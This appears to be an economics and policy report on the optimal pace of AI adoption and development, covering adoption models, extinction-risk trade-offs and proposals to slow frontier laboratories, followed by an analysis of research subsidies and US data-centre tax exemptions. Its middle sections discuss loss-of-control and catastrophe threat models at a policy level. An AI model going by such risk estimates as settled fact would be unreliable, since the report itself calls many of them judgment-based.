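| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Every sector has switched after about 43 years at the lower growth rate and 59 years at the higher one, which agrees with the "about 40" and "almost 60" years that Acemoglu and Lensman report.

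Surprisingly, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its adoption starts earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it becomes useful sooner. But from about year 22, its adoption should fall behind that of the slower-improving technology.

One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. A permanent loss to a sector that starts at 1 dollar a year is worth 71 dollars today if it grows by 2.6 per cent annually, and 500 dollars if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that delay gives up relatively little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. A year's delay loses about one five-hundredth of the total benefit at 3.8 per cent growth, compared with one seventy-first at 2.6 per cent.

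The journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), uses the same numbers and reaches the same dates as the working paper. It corrects a reversed inequality in the working paper's condition for adoption to accelerate. It also moves from an appendix to the main text the case in which the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. In that case, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the same is true if the damage stays constant as the technology improves.

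They think many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its abilities, since a system that writes better can also produce more convincing disinformation. This seems right for cyberattacks and weapons, but is less obvious for pupils who let a chatbot do their homework, because today's chatbots can already do most of it.

Modest changes to the inputs change the 40-year figure a lot, so it shouldn't be used as a timetable. If a disaster would become apparent after 2 years on average instead of 20, the technology that grows by 2.6 per cent reaches full adoption in about 11.5 years, and the faster-growing one in about 13. If only a tenth of uses are irreversible, the slower-growing technology takes about 22 years instead of 43.

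The discount rate matters just as much. Raising it from 4 to 5 per cent reverses the surprising result in the table, so that the faster-growing technology reaches full adoption after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The result therefore depends partly on the growth rate of 3.8 per cent being so close to the discount rate of 4 per cent. The model cannot handle growth at or above the discount rate, because the benefits would be infinite. That makes it a better guide to ordinary automation than to AI that raises growth to 10 or 30 per cent a year.

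The results about learning and irreversibility are the useful ones for policy, because a government can influence both. It can pay for tests that reveal harm sooner, and it can require hospitals to keep a working alternative to an AI system. Both measures would let the government allow faster adoption at the same level of risk.

Without regulation, firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. Suppose each firm bears the square root of its damage, so a firm that causes damage of 4 bears 2. At 2.6 per cent growth, every sector would then have switched after roughly 30 years instead of 43. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be a disaster for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt it. Slowing all sectors equally would not correct the order.

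### Harms that appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a model in which society discovers a technology's harm only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely. In the model, a slow rollout therefore also slows learning, which challenges the assumption that society learns about harm just by waiting.

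Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 in each if it turns out to be harmful. A government that could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 25 per cent. Let the probability be 30 per cent. Full adoption then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can stop if it is. There is a 70 per cent chance that AI is harmless and brings another 1 in the second period. If the government counts the second period at 0.9 of the first, this adds 0.63, for a total of 0.43. The gamble is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39 per cent. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61 per cent, but it has a minus sign where his own payoffs require a plus.)

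The government should be more cautious when adoption is irreversible. With the same payoffs and a 20 per cent probability of harm, it should begin with about 69 per cent of full adoption instead of all of it. If the probability of harm is 27 per cent, it should begin with about 45 per cent if it can learn, and adopt nothing otherwise.

The table shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption in Gans's model. "Optimists" are governments that would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more.

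| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt less at first; pessimists may adopt some |
| Through tests, or as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt less at first; pessimists do not change |

Gans notes that tests before release work well for medicines and building materials because these behave much the same in use as in the laboratory. Such tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it. Testers can probably find out before release whether an AI model helps someone build a weapon, but they need to see it used in classrooms to find out whether it makes pupils lazy.

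However, Gans also assumes that learning is proportional to use, so that half of full adoption would give half the chance of discovering the harm. Researchers can learn much more from the same amount of use in a good trial. If they gave a tutoring system to pupils in 200 randomly chosen schools, they could learn most of what there is to know about its effect on exam results while thousands of other schools went without it. His argument therefore supports early trials more strongly than it supports early adoption everywhere.

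*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In its model, a company can scale up a technology but cannot scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm than society does or gains more from success. The paper shows that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up by a given date. The regulator sets each new cap based on the latest evidence.

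The cap works because the company is at least as keen on the technology as society is. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something important soon, and society benefits from its caution too. The regulator also has no reason to drop the cap later, which matters because a company that expects a rule to be dropped will plan for that. But the model leaves out companies that hold back for other reasons, such as keeping prices high. A real regulator would also have to decide whether "scale" means computing power, users or something else.

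### How much risk faster growth is worth

Trials and gradual adoption help little if the first disaster kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a fixed chance each year of causing human extinction. Society has to decide how many years to run it.

Whether society should run the AI depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they consume. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars, or six times average yearly consumption. Society should run the AI as long as this multiple is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With growth of 10 per cent a year and a risk of 1 per cent, that ratio is 10, so running the AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only 5 and society should never switch the AI on. The cutoff is a yearly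 risk of about 1.7 per cent.

As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly compared with extra consumption, so at some point they should stop. How soon depends on their risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones gets these results for a yearly risk of 1 per cent:

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
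|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being has an upper limit. The average American is at 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so people would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, even for infinite wealth.

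Rich and poor people can therefore disagree about the right speed even if they agree about the danger. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8 per cent.

Jones finds one important exception to this caution. If AI also helps people live longer, much larger risks can be worth taking, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI would double everyone's remaining years, people who cared only about their life expectancy would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death. This reasoning leaves out future generations, who would never live if humanity died out.

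Jones says he made up the risks of 1 and 2 per cent. The model is most useful for showing that two people who both want to maximise human welfare can reach opposite conclusions because of a small difference in the risk or in how they value wealth.

A government can also spend money to make AI less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from American policymakers' value of 10 million dollars per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

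In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford GSB (2026) puts this at more than 310 billion dollars a year for the United States, and reports that the optimal amount exceeds 20 per cent of GDP in some scenarios. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that society should be willing to give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a risk of extinction that looks almost negligible. The share is larger when AI makes the economy grow faster, because people then have more to lose.

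These are estimates of what safety is worth, but how much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. If spending 5 per cent of GDP a year removed only a tenth of the 1 per cent risk, the benefits would be worth 0.5 per cent of GDP. Nobody has a good estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk. A small programme to measure this would be worth funding before a government committed hundreds of billions of dollars.

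### What a slowdown achieves if rivals go on

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Jones all assume that a single government decides for everyone, but real governments have to consider what other countries will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to the same limitation in earlier work by Naudé and Gries, who studied when a single developer should invest in advanced AI.

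This often makes little difference for adoption. A country that keeps an untested chatbot out of its schools protects its own pupils whatever its neighbours do. It also bears most of the drawbacks of the delay, so it has good reason to weigh them carefully against the protection. It may lose some business to foreign firms that adopt AI sooner, but it can copy what worked for them and learn from their mistakes.

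Development is different if the harm can cross borders. Suppose two countries are building advanced AI and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The combined chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent. If one country stops and the other does not change, the combined chance falls to 10 per cent. If one country instead slows down and uses the time to halve its own risk, the combined chance falls to 14.5 per cent. But if the other country responds by taking more risks to get ahead, and its own chance rises to 16 per cent, the combined chance is about 20 per cent, slightly higher than if neither country had slowed down.

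The rival could also become more careful. If it was hurrying mainly because it feared the leader, a slowdown by the leader gives it less reason to hurry. Which reaction is more likely depends on the rival's motives. A government can learn something about them by offering to slow down if the rival does the same and allows inspections.

The leading country's head start limits how long it can slow AI development alone. The AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. These estimates are based on judgment, but they show why a country that spreads AI adoption over decades could still pause development for only about a year before losing its lead.

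### The 2026 calls to pace development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in a September 2026 essay. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), he argues that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give researchers another year or two for safety research and testing. He also thinks that current models help safety researchers get much more done than before. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a slowdown, because one that applied equally to all companies would help the leading companies stay ahead. But the argument can still be right, and researchers could test the claim it rests on.

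The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways to slow a leading laboratory down:

- The laboratory stops improving its most advanced models for a time and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- It must devote minimum shares of its computing power to customers and to published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent.
- It may use only older models, for example nine months old, to help with its AI research.
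- It may not run a risk of existential catastrophe above a fixed level, for example 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The monthly limit is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at 1 per cent a month for 30 months would have about a 26 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The limit applies to each company separately, so with two such companies, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe is 45 per cent.

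Slowing down does not automatically make AI safer either. Some of the danger comes from each step to a more capable model, and some comes from using a dangerous model. A slower pace leaves the number of steps unchanged and adds months of use. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, keeping it in use for another year adds a risk of about 11 per cent. A pause therefore does little for safety if the laboratory only serves customers during it, unless people elsewhere use the time to make the next model safer.

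Gan calculates whether a government could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that a laboratory working at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. On the project's figures, the chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75 per cent. The government allows a delay of up to 12 months, because a rival could overtake after that, so development may take at most 30 months.

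Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes about 2.9 months with all the laboratory's computing power, the research takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes about 34 months, and the government cannot keep both promises.

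The laboratory also has to find time to develop the model. Gan proposes that it do only safety research at first and then follow its original development path. Catching up on part of the work then takes a smaller share of its computing power, which grows fourfold each year in his model. A laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop new models at the original speed, and can use the rest for safety research.

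In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. A company would struggle to survive two years without sales, so a government would probably have to pay for the plan or choose a milder one. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest plan needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose about 4 per cent of the five-year value.

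Gan takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the rival in his model does not react to the leader. His calculation is therefore more useful for finding the weak point in a proposal to slow down than for its numerical results. A government that promises to limit both risk and delay is relying on safety research progressing at a certain speed. It should measure that progress from the first month and decide in advance which promise it will break if the research is too slow.

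## Changing the speed with research funding and tax incentives

A government that wants faster progress in safety research, or in AI generally, usually has to pay for it. It can award grants, cut the taxes of companies that do research, or use the tax system to make chips and data centres cheaper. Economists have good evidence that research subsidies increase research, but they know much less about AI subsidies. American states are now trying to withdraw some of the largest AI subsidies, which are tax breaks for buildings and machines.

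### How each subsidy lowers costs

A grant pays for a project that officials have chosen. They can pick basic research, which benefits outsiders most, but they have to judge which projects are promising. A research tax credit refunds part of whatever a company spends on research, even if the research is for a product that mainly takes customers from a rival.

Some countries let companies deduct more than they spend on research. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) show how this works in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, a review of the evidence. At a corporate tax rate of 20 per cent, a company that deducts each dollar it spends on research saves 20 cents in tax. If it can deduct 1.50 dollars for each dollar spent, it saves 30 cents. Tax incentives reduced the cost of research by more than 30 per cent in France, Portugal and Chile. The US federal credit reduced it by only about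 5 per cent, mainly because it applies only to spending above a base level.

Companies normally have to deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit over several years, but a faster write-off lets them deduct it sooner. Suppose a company buys chips for 100 million dollars and pays 20 per cent tax. If it deducts the whole price at once, it saves 20 million now. If it deducts a fifth each year for five years, it saves 4 million a year, which is worth about 17.25 million today at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The faster write-off is therefore worth 2.75 million, or just under 3 per cent of the price. Robinson (2026) reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that a 2025 US tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, allows this full first-year deduction for servers, networking gear and some structures.

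A state can also exempt equipment from sales tax. Texas charges 6.25 per cent, or 6.25 million dollars on the same chips. Because a company can deduct sales tax from its profits, the exemption is worth about 5 million, nearly twice as much as the faster write-off.

A start-up can spend a grant immediately, but it gets nothing from a deduction until it has taxable profits, unless the law provides for refunds.

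### Evidence on grants and tax credits

Bloom and colleagues cite an estimate, based on thirty years of data on American firms, that society earns a return of about 60 per cent on research while the firm that pays for it earns about 15 per cent. Outsiders therefore gain about three times as much as the firm. Case studies can give much higher figures. The economist Zvi Griliches calculated an annual return of 700 per cent on hybrid corn research as of 1955, but he warned that this was like calculating the return on oil drilling from one successful well and ignoring the dry ones. His warning also applies to politicians who defend AI subsidies by pointing to the internet and satellite navigation, because both are successes.

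The evidence is strongest for tax credits. Bloom and colleagues compared studies across countries, American states and individual firms, and concluded that a 10 per cent fall in the after-tax cost of research leads to at least 10 per cent more research in the long run (an elasticity of at least 1).

In one of the most convincing studies, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined British tax relief that was more generous for firms below a certain size. The government changed the size limit, and they compared firms just below it with firms just above it, before and after the change. Such firms are otherwise similar, so the tax relief probably explains any difference between them. The firms that gained relief did more research and filed more patents. A 2016 version of the study puts the elasticity at about 2.6, and suggests it was so high because these firms had trouble raising money. The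 estimate is therefore a poor guide to how Google or Microsoft would respond.

Sabrina Howell used a similar method to study grants. The US Department of Energy ranks small firms that apply for research money, and she compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital and raised its revenue and patenting. Moretti and colleagues found that when governments gave firms 10 per cent more money for military research, the firms increased their own research spending by 3 per cent.

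Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, led private firms to file 2.7 more patents. They compared research areas whose funding differed for reasons that had little to do with how promising each area was.

But a grant can achieve little. Jacob and Lefgren compared academics who narrowly won a large NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. The winners published only about one more paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent, probably because many of the others found funding elsewhere.

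Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated in 2023 that American government research outside defence had returned 150 to 300 per cent since the Second World War. They studied budget changes that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy at the time. The benefits took many years to appear, which makes it hard to rule out other causes. The estimate is also an average over several decades of physics, medicine and agriculture, so it may not apply to AI.

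Van Reenen (2022) rates the quality of the evidence as high for tax credits and medium for grants. He expects credits to work in the short run and grants in the medium run. Credits are easier to study because a change in tax law affects thousands of firms at once, whereas officials give grants to the researchers they think most likely to succeed even without the money. The higher rating for credits therefore doesn't mean that they lead to better research.

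Companies can also exploit tax incentives by relabelling ordinary expenses as research, as many firms did after China changed its tax rules. An AI company could do this easily, because the same programmers often work on both research and products. Still, patents, productivity or jobs also rose after tax changes in several countries, so relabelling cannot explain the whole effect. The evidence is much less favourable for "patent boxes", which tax income from patents at a lower rate. Companies moved some patents to countries with patent boxes, but one study of several EU countries found no effect on invention.

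### How much of the money buys more research

Additionality is the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. To judge whether a subsidy is worthwhile, a government also needs to know how much of the cost it covers. A full grant for a project that would have gone ahead anyway adds no research, but a tax credit that covers a tenth of the cost can be worthwhile even if most of the research would have happened without it.

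Suppose a firm spends 10 billion dollars a year on AI research, and a credit cuts its cost by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the firm raises its spending to 11 billion. The additionality is about 9 per cent, since 1 billion of the 11 billion is new. The government refunds 1.1 billion and the firm pays 9.9 billion, slightly less than before, so taxpayers in effect pay for the whole increase.

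The firm may not get 1 billion dollars' worth of extra research either. If the number of scientists is fixed, a subsidy only makes companies bid against each other for the same people. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US government research spending had raised the pay of scientists and engineers. He also found that studies that ignored this could overstate the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Bloom and colleagues point out that some other studies find no such loss.

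AI research depends on top researchers and advanced chips, and both are scarce. By mid-2025, Meta had reportedly offered individual researchers packages of 100 million dollars (Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*). If half of the extra 1 billion dollars goes into higher pay and chip prices, real research rises by only about 0.5 billion dollars. Taxpayers then pay 2.20 dollars for each dollar of additional research.

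The credit can still benefit society overall. Most of the 1.1 billion dollars goes from taxpayers to shareholders, researchers and chip makers, who are also part of society. The loss comes mainly from the damage that taxes do to the rest of the economy. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage, the credit costs society about 330 million dollars. To make up for that, the extra research would have to give outsiders benefits worth about two-thirds of its 500 million dollar cost. It would easily do so if AI research brought outsiders three times what it brought the firm, as in the American estimate for research in general. The credit would not be worthwhile if the research also caused large unpriced harms.

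A government can get the same effect for much less money by crediting only spending above a base amount. With a base of 10 billion, the firm still saves 10 cents on each extra dollar, but the government pays 100 million instead of 1.1 billion. The base is hard to choose, however. If it equals last year's spending, the firm is discouraged from spending more now, because that would reduce its credit next year. If the government sets the base once and an AI company's research budget then grows tenfold, most of that budget earns the credit, even if it would have grown just as fast without it.

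Higher pay and chip prices also affect researchers who get no subsidy. Universities pay little or no profit tax, so they cannot use the credit, but they have to compete for the same people. A credit meant to speed up AI in general could therefore slow safety research at universities.

Over a longer period, more people train as researchers and manufacturers build more chip factories, so less of the subsidy goes into higher prices. A government can help by expanding university courses or admitting more skilled immigrants. Bloom and colleagues think these measures are likely to be more effective in the long run than tax credits or grants. They cite a study of American states from 1940 to 2000 in which a rise of one percentage point in immigrant graduates' share of the population increased patents per person by 9 to 18 per cent. Admitting trained researchers is also faster than expanding university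 courses, because they can start work on arrival.

### What AI subsidies have achieved

Few studies cover AI subsidies in particular. The broadest, *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity* by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, covers government support for AI in 42 countries. It compares inventors in countries that had introduced an AI policy with inventors in countries that had not, or had not yet. Few of the policies used tax relief. The United States and Britain leaned towards research grants and fellowships, while China funded firms directly, steered venture capital and built infrastructure.

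After a policy began, inventors filed more patents that differed from what others were working on. But compared with inventors elsewhere, they filed fewer patents overall, and other inventors cited their patents less. Output in countries with policies kept growing, but more slowly than in countries without them. It began to recover after three years, especially for the most important patents. Unusual projects take longer and fail more often, so the early relative decline does not necessarily mean the policies failed.

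The earlier draft is less favourable, finding that governments chose unusual projects and successful inventors but often missed the projects that turned out to matter most. The newer version stresses that because governments support risky work that companies avoid, they should tolerate failures. Both could be true, since a public fund should expect many failures but may still choose badly among risky projects.

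Patents are an imperfect measure of progress in AI, since companies can keep their best methods secret. The earlier draft also stops at patents filed in 2019, before generative AI became a large business. Its results are more useful for judging grants to inventors than for judging subsidies to companies that train the largest models today.

China's venture funds offer some evidence on direct support for firms. In a 2024 paper, Martin Beraja and colleagues compared government and private funds that invest in Chinese AI companies. Government funds spread their money over more regions and chose firms that looked weaker at first, but these firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors often invested after the government did. These results suggest that officials sometimes found good firms that private investors had overlooked. But weak firms also have more room to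 grow, and state backing may itself help a firm grow.

### Public money beside private investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the US federal research tax credit cost about 11 billion dollars a year across all industries before the AI boom. That is about 1.5 per cent of the four companies' planned investment.

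Public money therefore matters most where these companies spend little. A grant of 50 million dollars could transform a university's research on how to test AI systems, but the four companies plan to invest an average of about 83 million dollars an hour.

The cost of a tax break that covers all equipment, by contrast, grows with private investment. If half of the 725 billion were spent on equipment in the United States, the faster write-off in the earlier example would be worth about 10 billion dollars, nearly as much as the whole federal research credit. The actual cost could differ considerably, since it depends on interest rates, each company's tax position and how quickly companies could deduct equipment under the old rules.

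The write-off also makes machines cheaper compared with workers, so it affects the direction of innovation. Its effect on speed is doubtful while chips and electricity are scarce. If a company already wants every chip it can get, a 3 per cent discount mostly raises profits or chip prices.

### State tax exemptions for data centres

At least 38 American states offer data centres incentives, according to a tax specialist quoted in *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026). The most expensive are sales tax exemptions. In Texas, a qualifying data centre pays no state sales tax on servers, cooling systems, generators, software or electricity for up to 15 years. To qualify, it needs at least 100,000 square feet of space, 200 million dollars of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay above the local average. A data centre with 500 million dollars of investment and 40 jobs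 qualifies for 20 years.

These exemptions last much longer than the equipment. Data centres typically replace their servers about every five years, so a Texas campus that buys a billion dollars' worth each time could save $62.5 million on each of three purchases. A legislature that intends only to attract a new data centre therefore also subsidises its replacement servers.

The cost has risen far beyond what legislators expected.

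| State | Early figure for forgone revenue | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 14.6 million dollars for 2014–15 | 3.3 billion for 2028–29 (projected) |
| Ohio | About 130 to 136 million a year | More than 1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Georgia | 18 million in 2018 | 474 million in fiscal 2025 |
| Virginia | 1.3 billion in fiscal 2024 | 1.9 billion in fiscal 2025 |

The Texas figures come from National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. Each covers two years, and they differ by a factor of about 226. The Ohio figures come from WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks*. Georgia's figures cover only state taxes, while Virginia's also include local taxes. Wisconsin's legislature passed its exemption in 2023 with a budget summary that listed the lost revenue as "unknown", according to Isthmus' *How Wisconsin’s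 data center tax break came to be* (2026).

Even current estimates can differ widely. Robinson reports that Georgia's budget office put state and local losses at 2.5 billion dollars for 2026. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state, had projected 625 million dollars in lost state taxes for that year. Local taxes explain only part of the gap.

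### How many data centres would have come anyway

In 2022, University of Georgia researchers had almost no data on the state's new tax exemption for data centres, so they borrowed an estimate from Virginia that 90 per cent of data centre construction happened because of such an exemption. By 2025 they had records of 34 data centres and a database covering all 50 states. Using a model that allowed for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, they estimated that only 30 per cent of construction in Georgia was due to the exemption.

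This is closer to earlier research on business incentives. The Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, estimated in 2018 that 75 to 98 per cent of the time, firms would have made the same choice without the incentive, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). But a model can leave out factors that matter to companies, such as the supply of skilled workers, and Georgia's figure may not apply elsewhere.

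The summary that Georgia's state auditors first published, on Christmas Eve 2025, credited data centres with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent ones, but it mistakenly included data centres that would have come without the tax exemption. The corrected Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) attributes 30 per cent of those jobs to the exemption, or 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 permanent ones. The extra activity brought in 41.5 million dollars in state taxes, about 9 cents for each dollar the state gave up. The state's net loss in a single year was about 264,000 dollars per permanent job, not counting the construction jobs.

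Virginia still assumes that 90 per cent of its data center investment would not have come without its sales and use tax exemption. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in 5.35 billion dollars in state and local taxes over five years, while the exemption costs 3.23 billion, for a net gain of 2.11 billion. The department expects that the tenth of the investment that would have come anyway would have yielded 0.86 billion without the exemption, including sales tax. On these figures, the exemption leaves Virginia about 1.25 billion better off.

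The same calculation gives a very different result with Georgia's estimate that 70 per cent of the investment would have come anyway. Virginia would then have collected about 6 billion dollars without the exemption, so the exemption leaves it 3.9 billion dollars worse off.

| Share of investment due to the exemption | Virginia's revenue without it | Gain or loss from having it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 billion dollars | Gain of 1.25 billion |
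| 75% | 2.1 billion | About zero |
| 50% | 4.3 billion | Loss of 2.2 billion |
| 30% | 6.0 billion | Loss of 3.9 billion |

The exemption therefore raises revenue only if at least three-quarters of the investment depends on it. The department notes that a more recent analysis by the legislature's auditors put this share as high as 100 per cent. But Justice and Shepherd cite northern Virginia as an example of a market that grows rapidly once it has skilled workers and suppliers, which suggests that the exemption matters less there now than it once did. Virginia could run Georgia's model on its own data for a tiny fraction of the exemption's cost.

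Even when a state's tax exemption attracts a data centre, national computing power may not increase. Georgia's exemption, for example, might draw a data centre that would otherwise have been built in Tennessee. State exemptions therefore probably affect where companies build much more than how fast AI develops. A federal write-off applies in every state, so it gives companies no reason to prefer one over another.

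### The case for keeping the exemptions

*Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), from the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, calls repeal a mistake with "generational consequences". The title refers to a disagreement about what counts as a subsidy. Many tax economists think a sales tax should fall on consumer purchases, not business equipment, because businesses pass the tax on and customers then pay tax on tax. In their view, exempting servers corrects a fault in the tax.

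Texas Senator Joan Huffman, who wants to repeal her state's exemption, says data centres should pay the same sales tax as other businesses (Fox 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation* quotes her announcement). Whether an exemption favours data centres depends partly on how the state taxes other businesses. If it exempts factory machinery, taxing servers puts data centres at a disadvantage. If it taxes most business equipment, an exemption for data centres alone is a subsidy. The argument about tax on tax would justify exempting all business equipment, but not requiring a minimum investment of 200 million dollars.

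Supporters also point to other taxes that data centres pay. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, commissioned a study that found Texas data centres generated 3.2 billion dollars in other state and local taxes in 2024. That total includes taxes from data centres that would have come without the exemption, so it overstates what Texas would lose by repealing it.

The benefits to local governments are clearer, and a county can gain from a data centre even when the state loses. Georgia's evaluation describes a typical complex near Atlanta, worth more than 2 billion dollars, that pays about 27.8 million dollars a year in property tax after local discounts. In Virginia, localities receive about two-thirds of the expected tax revenue from data centres.

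Justice and Shepherd calculate that Georgia's economy gains 2.86 dollars of output for each dollar of forgone tax, compared with 1.32 dollars if the state collects the money and spends it on public services. This favours the exemption, but output is an incomplete measure of benefit. Electricians who build a data centre might otherwise have built something else, and a dollar spent on schools may bring most of its benefits decades later. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study for that state's legislature, attributes 74,000 jobs a year to the industry but says most of the economic benefits come from construction. Those benefits will fall if the building boom ends.

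### Which states changed course

Until 2025, states mostly made their tax exemptions for data centres more generous. That year, Virginia extended its exemption from 2035 to 2050, and Kentucky widened the one it had introduced in 2024. Florida, however, excluded most data centres below 100 megawatts from August 2025, while keeping the tax break for the largest facilities.

In 2026, many states began to pull back from data center tax incentives. The sources for the changes below are Leddy, MultiState (which tracks state legislation), and Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026).

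| State | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Paused its sales-tax exemption until June 2029 |
| Illinois | Governor paused new incentive agreements from 1 July |
| Maine | Excluded data centres opening from 1 August from certain incentives |
| Massachusetts | Held off accepting applications for its exemption |
| Nebraska | Governor ended access to the main state incentive programme; legislators repealed a narrower exemption |
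| Ohio | Stopped considering new applications after May |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for refurbishing urban data centres |

Other states were still deciding. Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke its exemption. Texas legislators filed at least five repeal bills in November, and 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect signed Huffman's bill. Washington's governor proposed ending his state's last exemption for new data centres, and he expects the change to raise more than 25 million dollars a year.

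Virginia kept its tax exemption for data centres but added a tax on the electricity they use. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, up to an industry-wide total of 600 million dollars a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about 9.6 million dollars. The cap is less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. The industry reaches the cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The state refunds anything it collects above that, so further growth in electricity use raises no more money.

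Rising costs were one reason for these changes, but people were also angry about electricity bills, water use and noise, and many states were short of money. The head of an AI industry association told Bloomberg Tax, in *Data Center Tax Breaks at Risk as States Rethink Cost and Impact*, that repeal would have been "unthinkable" three years earlier. A state can regret a tax break that worked as planned if it no longer wants data centres.

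### Which subsidies governments are likely to regret

Whether a government will regret a subsidy depends on how much additional investment it causes and on whether faster AI development turns out to be good. A subsidy that mostly pays for investment that would have happened anyway wastes money either way, but it does little to speed up AI. If a subsidy causes a lot of new investment, it brings large benefits when AI is developing too slowly and does the most harm when AI is developing too fast. People who fear rapid AI development should therefore worry more about a well-designed research credit for the leading laboratories than about Georgia's exemption.

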